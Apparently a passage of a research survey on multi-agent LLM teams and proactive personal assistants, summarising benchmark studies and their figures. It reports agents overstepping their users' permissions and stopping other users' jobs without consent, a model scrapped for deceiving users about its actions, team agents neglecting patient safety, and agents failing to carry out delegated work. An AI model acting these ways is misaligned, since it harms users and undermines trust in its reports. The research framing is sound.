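When the order is fixed, the program gives the task to the first agent, passes its output to the next agent, and stops after a set number of turns or rounds. HoLLMwood's screenwriting agents mostly work this way.

*LLM Discussion* (2024) has several LLMs brainstorm together over multiple rounds, exploring ideas before they settle on answers. The designers, rather than the agents, decided when to move between the three phases of the discussion, and each phase has its own prompts. The LLMs have different personas because they otherwise tend to produce similar ideas. On four benchmarks, the method's answers were more original and more elaborate than those of single models and earlier multi-agent methods.

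In Multi-Agent Debate, two agents argue before a judge, which decides when to stop. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) proposes this method because a model that criticizes its own answer stops producing new thoughts once it is confident, even if the answer is wrong. A second agent that argues back is meant to prevent this. The debate works best if the agents disagree moderately and the judge ends it at the right time. The judge may be unfair when the debaters run on different models.

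The main weakness of a fixed order is that unexpected findings can't change earlier steps. If the agent researching the lighthouse story discovers that the keeper's lamp did not exist in 1890, the plot stays as it is unless the designers included a step for revising it. Similarly, the hero in the CollabStory example kept lifting his trophy because no model could send the story back.

### Coordinators

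A coordinator can change the order as the work proceeds. It divides the task, gives each part to an agent, collects the results, then combines them or assigns more work.

*MaCTG* (2024), the survey's example of a fully agent-driven pipeline, uses this method for programming. Management agents plan the project, and agents below them write its modules. Other agents test and assemble the code, and the plan can change along the way. To save money, a large model (DeepSeek-V3) does the planning and a much smaller one (Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) writes the code. However, according to Lin and colleagues, humans defined the agents' roles.

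A coordinator fails when it doesn't know what the other agents can do. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, built a customer-service team in which one agent talks to the customer and plans, a second uses the database, and a third advises on company policy. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools. About three quarters of its orders to change a record did not go through exactly as written.

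### Picking speakers and volunteering

A model can coordinate agents by choosing who speaks next instead of assigning tasks. It reads the shared conversation, picks an agent, adds that agent's reply, and repeats. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a similar system that uses a blackboard, a shared space that all the agents can read. The system selects the next agents to act based on the blackboard's contents, and continues until the agents agree. This is more flexible than fixed turns, but an agent that spots a mistake has to wait to be selected, and a selecting model that hasn't noticed the mistake has no particular reason to pick that agent.

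Agents can also volunteer. Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, used this method to answer questions from large, disorganised collections of files:

1. The main agent posts a request on the blackboard without addressing anyone.
2. Each helper agent, which knows one group of files, decides whether it can contribute.
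3. Volunteers reply on a separate board that only the main agent reads, so they don't influence one another.
4. The main agent uses or ignores the replies.

For instance, if the main agent needs figures on wildfires, the helper that has studied the wildfire files can answer, even if the main agent doesn't know that this helper exists. The system solved 13% to 57% more problems, in relative terms, than the best alternative, and the alternatives included a coordinator that assigned tasks. The main agent still divides the problem, but *AgentFugue* (2026) has no central agent. Its agents share their progress with one another, and the team uses the answer from the agent that reports the most confidence.

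Volunteering fails when every agent leaves the work to the others, or when the most confident agent is wrong.

### When a team does better than one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four team designs. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralized team has a coordinator, while agents in a decentralized team debate directly with one another. A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct contact between agents. The expanded 2026 version covers nine models, six sets of tasks and 260 combinations of model, task and design.

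The table shows the single agent's average score and each team's percentage change from that score. For example, the centralized team scored 63.1% on financial analysis, compared with 34.9% for the single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
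| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Financial analysis suits a team because agents can study the news, the company's filings and its operations at the same time. The Minecraft tasks, by contrast, are sequential. A single agent makes a wall by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and then crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three separate agents, although only the crafting agent was necessary. The messages between them used up effort that the task needed.

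Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. Their statistical model contains two terms for the number of agents. If P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average, extra agents help when

0.040 − 0.236 × P > 0

This gives P < 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. But the estimate of 0.040 is very uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.074 to 0.155). Those values would put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it, so 45% is a rough guide at best. In a sixth set of tasks, which agents did from the command line, the single agent scored only 34.4%, yet the centralized team did 19.2% worse.

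Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63% of tasks on average, compared with 53.4%).

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule in a new setting, in which agents handled customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations, with a model playing the customer. Of 13 valid comparisons between a centralized team and a single agent, the team lost 12 and tied one. On average it did 28 percentage points worse. It also lost both comparisons in which the rule predicted a win for the team, by 13 and 22 points. With no limit on its budget, the team at best matched the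 single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process).

This is strong evidence against that particular team, but weaker evidence against teams in general, because its planning agent couldn't see the tool descriptions. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not run the full experiment with it. They also could not tell whether teams help less as single agents improve, which is the central claim behind the rule.

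### Safety in teams

A team of agents can complete its task and still behave worse than a single agent would have. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this with five Claude models. All the agents in a team ran on the same model and shared a goal.

In the first task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. They could not do both, so the experiment measured which goal they would give up. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. Catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

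A single agent wrote the whole program. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models.

The second task was to write a program that recommends 50 news articles, with one goal of getting views and another of avoiding misinformation. Teams again did worse on safety, but this time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the single agent, or even from tests of the team on a different task.

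In the third, teams wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, whose requests ranged from managing factory waste to evading sanctions. A model scored the proposals on ethics. Teams running on Opus 4.1 and some running on Opus 4.7 scored clearly lower than a single agent. The gaps were smaller for the other models.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the social-psychology term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. A coder who writes one module may never run the whole program, or may see it miss patients and regard fixing it as someone else's job. In these teams, no agent took charge of patient safety because each stayed within its assigned task. That is usually good behaviour, since an agent that rewrites other people's files can do harm.

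To test this explanation, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, discovered that the program was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents.

Across the five models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than teams. Most of this gap disappeared when the analysis compared teams and single agents that behaved alike. Adjusting for testing reduced it to 18.4 points, adding discovery reduced it to 16.8, and adding attempts to fix the problem reduced it to 3.9, so the three behaviours together accounted for 84% of the gap.

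This is good evidence, but it does not prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap. The researchers assigned the team designs at random, but they only observed the behaviours. The model that labelled the transcripts also knew how each program had performed, although it had to support each label with a quotation. For the news recommender, the same analysis explained only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant, so something else must have caused most of the gap there.

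### Why a safety lead helped

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to make the teams safer. The table shows how many percentage points some of these methods added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the five models.

| Change | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
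| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Replacing the team with one agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

One of the eight coders was the safety lead, which was responsible for the safety of the complete program and could change any file, whoever had written it. Adjusting for testing, discovery and repair removed most of its estimated benefit on the sepsis task, which suggests that it helped by getting the team to do these things.

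The specification seems to have worked differently. The project manager wrote the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, and every coder received a copy. Teams with a specification didn't test more or find more problems. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious within their own modules, which would explain why the lead and the specification worked best together. The combination was the most reliable change across models and tasks. On the consulting task with Opus 4.1, combining an independent ethics lead with a specification also gave the best results.

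Group chat gave agents a way to raise problems but didn't make anyone responsible for solving them. On the sepsis task, it added 54 points with Mythos Preview and subtracted 3 with Opus 4.6. Mutual critique was also unreliable, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A reviewer could approve a coder's work or ask for changes but could not fix the program. The reviewers controlled one part of the work, while the safety lead had authority over all of it.

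Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system didn't reliably help either. This is consistent with the idea that responsibility has little effect when every coder shares it.

However, a higher safety score comes with higher spending. A program that treats every patient catches all the sepsis cases but spends $4,000 on each person. With Mythos Preview, teams with a safety lead caught more cases than the single agent did, though a hospital may or may not want that balance between safety and spending. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent as their standard for good behaviour and tested only Claude models.

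### One agent for each user

The agents in those teams had a common goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each agent a different user, and the users had to share something. The users were researchers sharing an overnight computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for adding code to a project, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, or groups of friends or travellers sharing an order or a booking. They compared these agents with a single coordinator that served all the users.

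The coordinator did better in all four settings. The table shows results for two Claude models. The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible, and the third gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: one agent per user | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: one agent per user |
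|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

For group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

Larger teams left more of the work undone. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents had the opposite problem and stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per session, while Opus 5 agents never did. Sessions with such interference usually scored higher because at least one agent was setting priorities, but the users whose jobs were stopped would probably have objected.

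Messaging between agents didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when the agents could not message one another but could still read shared patient notes (81.0%, against 69.5% with messaging, in matched sessions). In group orders, the important request had nearly always been sent to the agent placing the order, but in about a third to a half of sessions that agent completed the checkout before the message reached its context.

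The remedies depended on the problem. A team lead improved the use of the computing budget. For group orders, rerunning the failed sessions fixed 45.5% of them with Opus 5, and letting only a lead check out did no better. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1%. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team from 71% to 95%, above its coordinator. Separate agents can therefore work well, but Paliskara and colleagues point out that agents that meet in a shared workspace may have no lead and no common instructions.

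Besides working alone, the coordinator had the advantage of receiving every user's request directly. When patients gave all their information in one call instead of several, the gap between the team and the coordinator nearly closed for some models.

The teams divide the work as follows:

| | Multi-Agent Debate | MaCTG | Sepsis team | Agents sharing a computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | User | User | Researchers | Each user separately |
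| Who divides it into sub-goals? | Nobody, since the debaters work on one answer | Planning agents | Project manager agent | Each agent, for its own user |
| Who starts each step? | Fixed turns, until the judge stops them | Agents | Project manager, then coders | Each agent |
| Who judges the result? | Judge | Testing agents | No particular agent, unless there is a safety lead | No particular agent |
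| Who can stop or undo it? | Judge, or whoever runs the program | Whoever runs the program | Whoever runs the program, and a safety lead can change any file | Any agent can stop another's jobs |

### More creative than human teams

Agent teams seem to do much better when the task is to come up with ideas. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,541 ideas from agent teams with 341 from human teams. The teams worked on problems including plastic waste, staff turnover, and an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry".

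GPT-4.1 rewrote all the ideas in a similar style so that the wording wouldn't reveal their source. Five trained human judges then rated each idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing where it came from. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' ideas averaged 0.532 for novelty and the humans' 0.309. Usefulness did not differ significantly, at 0.583 for agents and 0.569 for humans. The creativity score, which is the product of the two ratings, averaged 0.297 for agent teams and 0.151 for human teams.

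Much of this advantage came from the models rather than from teamwork. A single agent using OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with high reasoning effort scored 0.306, and the best team design with the same model scored 0.345. The single agent achieved about 80% of that team's lead over humans. Choosing the best of several designs after seeing the scores probably makes the benefit of teamwork look a little larger than it is.

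Discussion mattered more for GPT-4.1, which does less reasoning by itself. Its teams scored 0.212 without discussion and 0.308 when they repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with the existing ones. Teams of six did no better than teams of three. Giving the agents different personas, as LLM Discussion does, did not raise creativity either. It made the ideas less novel but more useful.

The human teams were mostly students and job-seekers rather than experts, and had up to 12 minutes per problem. Experts with more time might have done better, especially on usefulness.

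The result is compatible with the safety failures because brainstorming demands less of a team. A bad suggestion does little harm if another agent offers a better one, and no agent has to take responsibility for a working system. The judges also rated how practical each idea sounded, but nobody had to carry out the ideas.

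## Personal assistants that start work unasked

A personal assistant can also start work without an assignment, unlike the agent teams in the previous section, by looking for tasks in its user's messages, calendar and files. Several such assistants came out in 2026, and researchers have tested whether current models can identify when this help is welcome and how far to take it.

### The assistants of 2026

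OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on users' own computers, started the trend in January. PCWorld (2026) describes users installing a team of agents, giving them goals and leaving them to work. Meta's Muse is a consumer agent that is free to use. Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). This gives Meta a financial reason to have Muse suggest purchases, including some that users would rather not hear about.

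On September 29, OpenAI launched dots, which its *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents built to handle everything". TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reports that each dot has its own computer in the cloud. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists tasks including scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems. The journalist Casey Newton tried a dot that turned down a radio invitation because it clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer, and helped with an insurance form by finding the lease and checking budget documents.

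A user can still delete a draft, but a refusal reaches someone else as soon as the agent sends it. OpenAI's controls therefore include access permissions and a way to review and approve actions. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that ChatGPT's Wallet feature needs the user's approval to complete a purchase, and that dots can now sign in to websites with a password manager.

Anthropic's Claude Duet is an agent that looks after its user's inbox, calendar and follow-ups, and messages the user when something needs attention. It came out as a research preview in October, and Dotson (2026) reported on the launch in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals*.

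Approval protects users only if the agent describes its work truthfully. The day before it launched dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. Dots ran on the older GPT-6 Astra instead.

### When to start, when to work and how far to go

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* breaks initiative into separate design choices, including what prompts the agent to look for work, when it does the work, and how far it goes without the user.

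A request, an event or the agent's own review of its user's affairs can trigger proactive work. A request does so if the agent goes beyond it, for example by repairing a second defect while fixing the error the user reported. An event such as a calendar notice ten minutes before a meeting might lead the agent to fetch the notes from the previous meeting. In a review, the agent might notice that the user's unfinished paper lacks a human evaluation.

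The agent can then work while the user is active ("interaction time") or away ("sleep time"). Work that isn't worth an interruption under Horvitz's rule may still be worth doing overnight. Waiting can also free up computing power for what the user is doing now. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told Ortiz that dots were at first available only to Pro subscribers partly because they use so much computing power.

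Intervention depth has three levels: preparing, suggesting and executing. When preparing, an agent gathers or organises material without showing it to the user or changing anything. When suggesting, it presents its work for review. When executing, it acts without asking for further confirmation.

In one of the researchers' examples, an agent prepares a flight rebooking while its user sleeps. In the morning it asks for approval, books the flight when the user agrees, and later returns to work it had put off.

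If the airline cancels the user's flight at 1 a.m., the cancellation is an event trigger. If the agent finds the problem during a nightly check of the week's travel, the trigger is its own review. The agent can look for seats overnight without disturbing the user, but it might have to wake her if the last seat is about to go. Finding seats is preparation, and showing her the best option is a suggestion. If she has already told the agent to rebook cancelled flights, it can execute the booking at once.

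| | Agent asks before booking | User has delegated rebooking |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | User, by planning the trip | User, by planning the trip |
| Who divides it into sub-goals? | Agent | Agent |
| Who starts each step? | Agent starts the search, and the user's approval starts the booking | Agent |
| Who judges the result? | User, before the booking | Agent, then the user in the morning |
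| Who can stop or undo it? | User, by refusing | User, if the airline allows changes |

The two arrangements differ only in depth, but under the second the user's authority over the booking depends on the airline's refund policy.

### A week with a simulated user

Tests of such agents started in 2024 with ProactiveBench, which Lu and colleagues built for their desktop assistant. Proactivity-Gym, from *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, simulates seven to ten days, so that an agent's actions affect what happens later.

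In one of the ten scenarios, a user called Jordan asks, "Is that M27 really £150?" The M27, a monitor, does cost £150, but Jordan also needs a £10 cable to connect it to his laptop. A good agent mentions the cable and arranges to check the stock on Tuesday. On Tuesday Jordan has only 20 minutes on the phone, but reviewing the purchase takes 10 minutes and discussing the warranty takes 20. Orders close at noon and the warranty can wait, so the agent should deal with the purchase first.

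What the assistant may do without asking depends on which version of Jordan it is serving. The Operator lets it spend the £160, while the Reviewer and the Planner want to approve the order first. All three want to approve any refund claim.

The researchers tested nine models, each in up to three harnesses, which are the programs that give a model its tools, memory and permissions. They ran each of the 23 combinations 90 times. The table shows some of the results.

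| Model and harness | Useful work (0–100) | Chose the urgent task and deferred the other | Matched the user's preferred depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 67.4 | 62.2% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.7 | 41.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, OpenClaw | 57.4 | 25.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, Codex | 50.0 | 10.0% | 51.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, Codex | 14.4 | 0.6% | 44.0% |

Averaged over its two harnesses, Claude Opus 5 was the best model, with a score of 65.1 for useful work, but it matched the preferred depth in only 52.4% of cases. Qwen 3.5 2B, the tiny model in the last row, did very little useful work yet matched the preferred depth in 44.0% of cases. Being good at the work seems to help surprisingly little with choosing how much of it to do. Giving GPT 5.6 Sol more time to reason raised its useful work score from 50.0 to 58.9 but hardly changed how often it matched the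 preferred depth.

Many of the mismatches came from the models doing too little. When the user had fully delegated a task, the models made no valid attempt to carry it out in 77.21% of cases. Even Opus 5 made no valid attempt in 45.96%. An agent that keeps asking for permission it already has adds to the reading and approving that its user was trying to hand over.

On average, models chose the urgent task 44.32% of the time but explicitly deferred the other one only 10.8% of the time. An agent that reviewed Jordan's purchase but never mentioned the warranty got no credit for deferring work. The low deferral scores therefore reflect missing plans for later at least as much as bad priorities.

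Jordan's preferences are also easier to infer than most people's. Fixed rules determine whether he approves a request, and a language model only puts the decision into words. This keeps the runs comparable and prevents a careless reply from granting extra permissions. But it also means that every task has a correct depth, which the agent could in principle work out from the record. Real users may not know how much they want to delegate until an agent does something they dislike.

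Two model judges, from the Qwen and Gemini families, rated how much a user would trust each agent. Opus 5 scored 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.60 for competence, even though it chose the wrong depth about half the time. Across runs, the trust ratings correlated strongly with useful work (0.70) but only weakly with matching the preferred depth (0.23). The judges seem to have given high trust ratings to any agent that did good work, whether or not it had permission.

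### What people accepted

People were much less forgiving. The researchers asked 30 students and professionals who knew LLMs well to read 14 scenarios and imagine being the user.

Some scenarios compared immediate help with help prepared overnight. In one, the user is finishing a job application due that evening, which needs 8 points of their daily AI allowance. The agent offers to use 6 points immediately to write up the user's work history for a different application, which would leave only 4 for the urgent one. When help was correct but competed with the user's current work in this way, participants accepted it in 26.7% of cases. They accepted help prepared while the user was away in 97.8% of cases, even when it needed correcting the next morning.

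These two figures measure slightly different things, because the 97.8% comes from asking whether people would rather fix flawed material or make it themselves. When the agent's work was the same and only its timing changed, acceptance still rose by 67.7 percentage points. But help that uses up the resources for an urgent task is easy to refuse, so a milder comparison is more informative about ordinary interruptions. When helping immediately would take ten minutes of the user's time and threaten no deadline, 64.4% still preferred to have the work done while the user was away. One person who disagreed pointed out that nobody can correct an agent overnight if it goes in the wrong direction.

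Participants also followed four agents through a simulated week and rated their trust after days 2, 4 and 7. All the agents did the work correctly, but some ignored the user's wishes about depth. For example, one user wanted to approve every study session before the agent added it to her calendar. The agent asked on day 2, but on day 4 it added a session without asking. The session was suitable and didn't clash with anything, so the agent's only mistake was not asking first.

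Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent switched from the preferred depth to the wrong one, and rose by 1.27 when it switched the other way. When an agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust ended at 3.43, a full point below where it had started, even though participants considered the final action entirely appropriate.

The 1.86-point drop covers both overstepping and doing too little. One participant stopped trusting an agent because it had twice asked for approval after the user told it not to. But people minded overstepping more. Participants also had to choose between an agent that respected the user's preferred depth but left something out and one that did complete work at the wrong depth. They chose the respectful agent 68.3% of the time when the user wanted to approve actions, but only 15.0% of the time when the user had delegated everything,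 so most people would put up with an unnecessary question to get complete work.

The study probably shows how people react to disobedience better than how they react to misjudgement. The user in the calendar scenario asked the agent to seek approval on day 1 and repeated the request on day 3, the day before the agent ignored it. Someone who never stated a preference might be more forgiving. Participants also had nothing at stake, since they were reading about another person's calendar.

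### Help that comes too early or goes too far

In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people judge agents' actions directly. They built 50 simulated personal environments with email, calendar, chat, contacts and a wallet, and wrote eight scenarios for each. Each scenario has four to six events around a single need, such as a missing item for a future trip, a stalled activity, a possible loss or an optional benefit.

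The researchers stopped each scenario at different points and asked an agent what it would do. The agent saw only the events up to that point, but it could search a database and text files before choosing one action or none. Every scenario had at least one point when it was too early to act and a later one when it was too late. The files also contained a fact the agent needed to make a good decision, such as whether the user had authorised a purchase.

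Ten models produced 8,000 responses, and 20 annotators judged whether each was acceptable. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 72.88%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 69.75%. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reached 56.63%.

Annotators also recorded what was wrong with the 3,575 responses they rejected. In 61.20% of these, the agent had acted too early, done too much, or both, which Pei and colleagues call over-proactivity. Acting too early was almost three times as common as acting too late, and doing too much was about twice as common as doing too little.

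An agent can go too far without choosing a drastic type of action. In one scenario, a stored permission allowed the agent to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent those two words, and the annotator accepted the response. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive. The two responses would rank the same on a scale of intervention depth, because both agents acted by sending a message.

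Among the responses that annotators rejected despite good timing, 52.81% of reminders gave too little help, while 76.28% of executions went too far. Making agents more cautious overall would therefore improve their actions but leave many of their reminders unhelpful.

The 61.20% doesn't measure how often real assistants overstep, because the researchers decided how many early moments to include, and a test with more of them would give agents more chances to act too soon. The researchers also called the model "a proactive personal Agent" in its instructions, which may have encouraged it to act, although they told it to intervene only when this was useful.

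A single annotator judged each response, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree. This could matter a lot, since the two raters in the study by Levy and colleagues often disagreed about which unrequested question was better. For 165 of HALO's 400 scenarios, the two reviewers also disagreed about whether to approve the scenario. The same annotator judged every model's responses to a given scenario, which makes the ranking of models fairer, but the overall level of acceptability still depends on the tastes of 20 people from broadly similar backgrounds.

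### Why never holding back scores badly

In HALO, Qwen3.8-27B scored 0% for missed help, the best possible score, but only 55.13% of its responses were acceptable. An agent misses help only when it stays silent but should have acted, and Qwen stayed silent in just three of its 800 responses.

The published percentages make it possible to work out the number of responses of each kind:

| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
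|---|---|---|
| Times it acted | 559 | 797 |
| Actions that annotators accepted | 401 | 438 |
| Times it stayed silent | 241 | 3 |
| Silences that annotators accepted | 182 | 3 |
| Silences that missed needed help | 59 | 0 |
| Acceptable responses out of 800 | 583 | 441 |

Qwen actually gave acceptable help more often than Gemini did, 438 times against 401. It lost because Gemini was right to stay silent another 182 times. Gemini paid for this by missing 59 chances to help, which is a small price for avoiding so many unwanted interventions. (The models did not face exactly the same moments, but the ranking stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for this.)

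More initiative can still be an improvement, but whether an agent should act more often depends on what it already gets wrong. At moments both models encountered, Qwen3.8-27B acted 27 percentage points more often than the smaller and older Qwen3.5-9B, and its responses were acceptable 14 points more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted 29 points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its responses were acceptable 15 points less often. It gained about 6 points from additional good actions and lost about 21 by acting when it should have stayed silent.

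If a measure counts only the times an assistant failed to offer needed help, an assistant that offers help constantly will get a perfect score. Users would soon turn that assistant off, as they would a smoke alarm that never stops ringing.

### Needs that agents miss

Other tests focus on help that agents fail to give. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduced PROBE, a benchmark in which an agent receives about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents belonging to an imaginary employee. A few of them together reveal a problem that nobody has pointed out, such as a missing document that is holding up a project. The agent must find the relevant files, describe the problem, and choose the one action out of about 25 that solves it. For the missing document, it might have to remind the colleague responsible rather than complain to management or write the document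 itself.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did best, both scoring 40% for the final action, though newer models have since overtaken them. Agents received half marks for choosing the right action with most of its important details, so the share of complete solutions may have been lower than 40%. Choosing the wrong kind of action accounted for only about a tenth of the errors models made after identifying the problem. Most failures came earlier, when models misidentified the cause or the person responsible.

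Much of the difficulty comes from the amount of reading. When the researchers removed the irrelevant files and summarised the rest, three people scored an average of 71% for identifying the problem and 67% for the action. Nobody tested people on the full set of files, which is about 100 times as long, so these figures don't show that people would do better than the models.

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) examines needs that users imply in conversation. In one example, a user has finished planning an event installation and mentions that she will load her hatchback after work the next day. One model wishes her a safe drive, while another suggests packing the car in reverse order so that the projector stand and extension cord come out first.

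The benchmark has 624 such opportunities in 198 conversations. Some call for noticing a single detail or combining several. Others arise after the user has said the task is complete, and these proved hardest for all 16 models. GPT-5.5 did best and took 37.2% of them, while 14 models took fewer than 20%. Qwen3.5-397B noticed single details in 72.9% of cases, but it offered something useful in only 17.0% of cases where the user had said the task was complete. In most failures, the model ended with a polite, generic closing or repeated work it had already delivered.

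People appear to want this kind of help. Harfi and colleagues gave a model the criteria for a good proactive reply and had it answer again. Raters preferred the new reply to its ordinary one in 80% of 144 comparisons, not counting ties. The model could evidently give better replies but didn't by default. However, the criteria told it which details mattered in that conversation, so the result shows that people like well-chosen advice. An agent without the criteria might offer worse advice. Raters also read only a single reply, so their preference may not hold after a week of them.

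These results also depended on a model judge. GPT-5.4 wrote the criteria and scored the answers, and under its scoring GPT-5.5 led the next model by 25.5 points on the opportunities after sign-off. The lead shrank to 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6, though these comparisons used a smaller set of conversations and counted partial successes. With both judges, GPT-5.5 still came first and the opportunities after sign-off were still the hardest.

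### Reconciling too much and too little

HALO's agents mostly did too much, while those in Proactivity-Gym often did nothing even when they had permission. These findings are compatible because they concern different decisions. About 69% of the responses in HALO were reminders and similar prompts, and many came before there was anything useful to say. In Proactivity-Gym, the agents failed to act on tasks that the user had already handed over. The same assistant could easily make both mistakes, by bringing up a trip too early and then asking whether to book it after the user had already given permission.

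PROBE and ProactBench can't reveal over-proactivity, because every case in PROBE contains a problem to solve and ProactBench scores only moments when its planning model has identified something worth adding. An agent trained only on these two tests might well end up like Qwen3.8-27B in HALO, which almost never stayed silent.

Replacing the annotators with a model would not easily correct this. Pei and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 7,600 of their annotators' decisions, and it predicted 56.0% of other decisions correctly. Since annotators accepted about 55% of all responses, a judge that accepted everything might have done almost as well. The training also made the model worse at recognising when an agent had acted at the wrong time or gone too far. Larger models may do better, but the much higher trust ratings from the judges in Proactivity-Gym suggest that they could also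 miss these errors.

Looking things up before deciding seems to help with both kinds of mistake. In HALO, annotators accepted 59.0% of reminders when the agent had read something in the user's files or database and 40.8% when it hadn't. A gap of about 9 points remained when the researchers compared responses at the same moments and adjusted for the model, since better models might read more. Reading also came before good decisions to do nothing. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran an average of 16.7 commands before silences that annotators accepted and 14.7 before actions they accepted.
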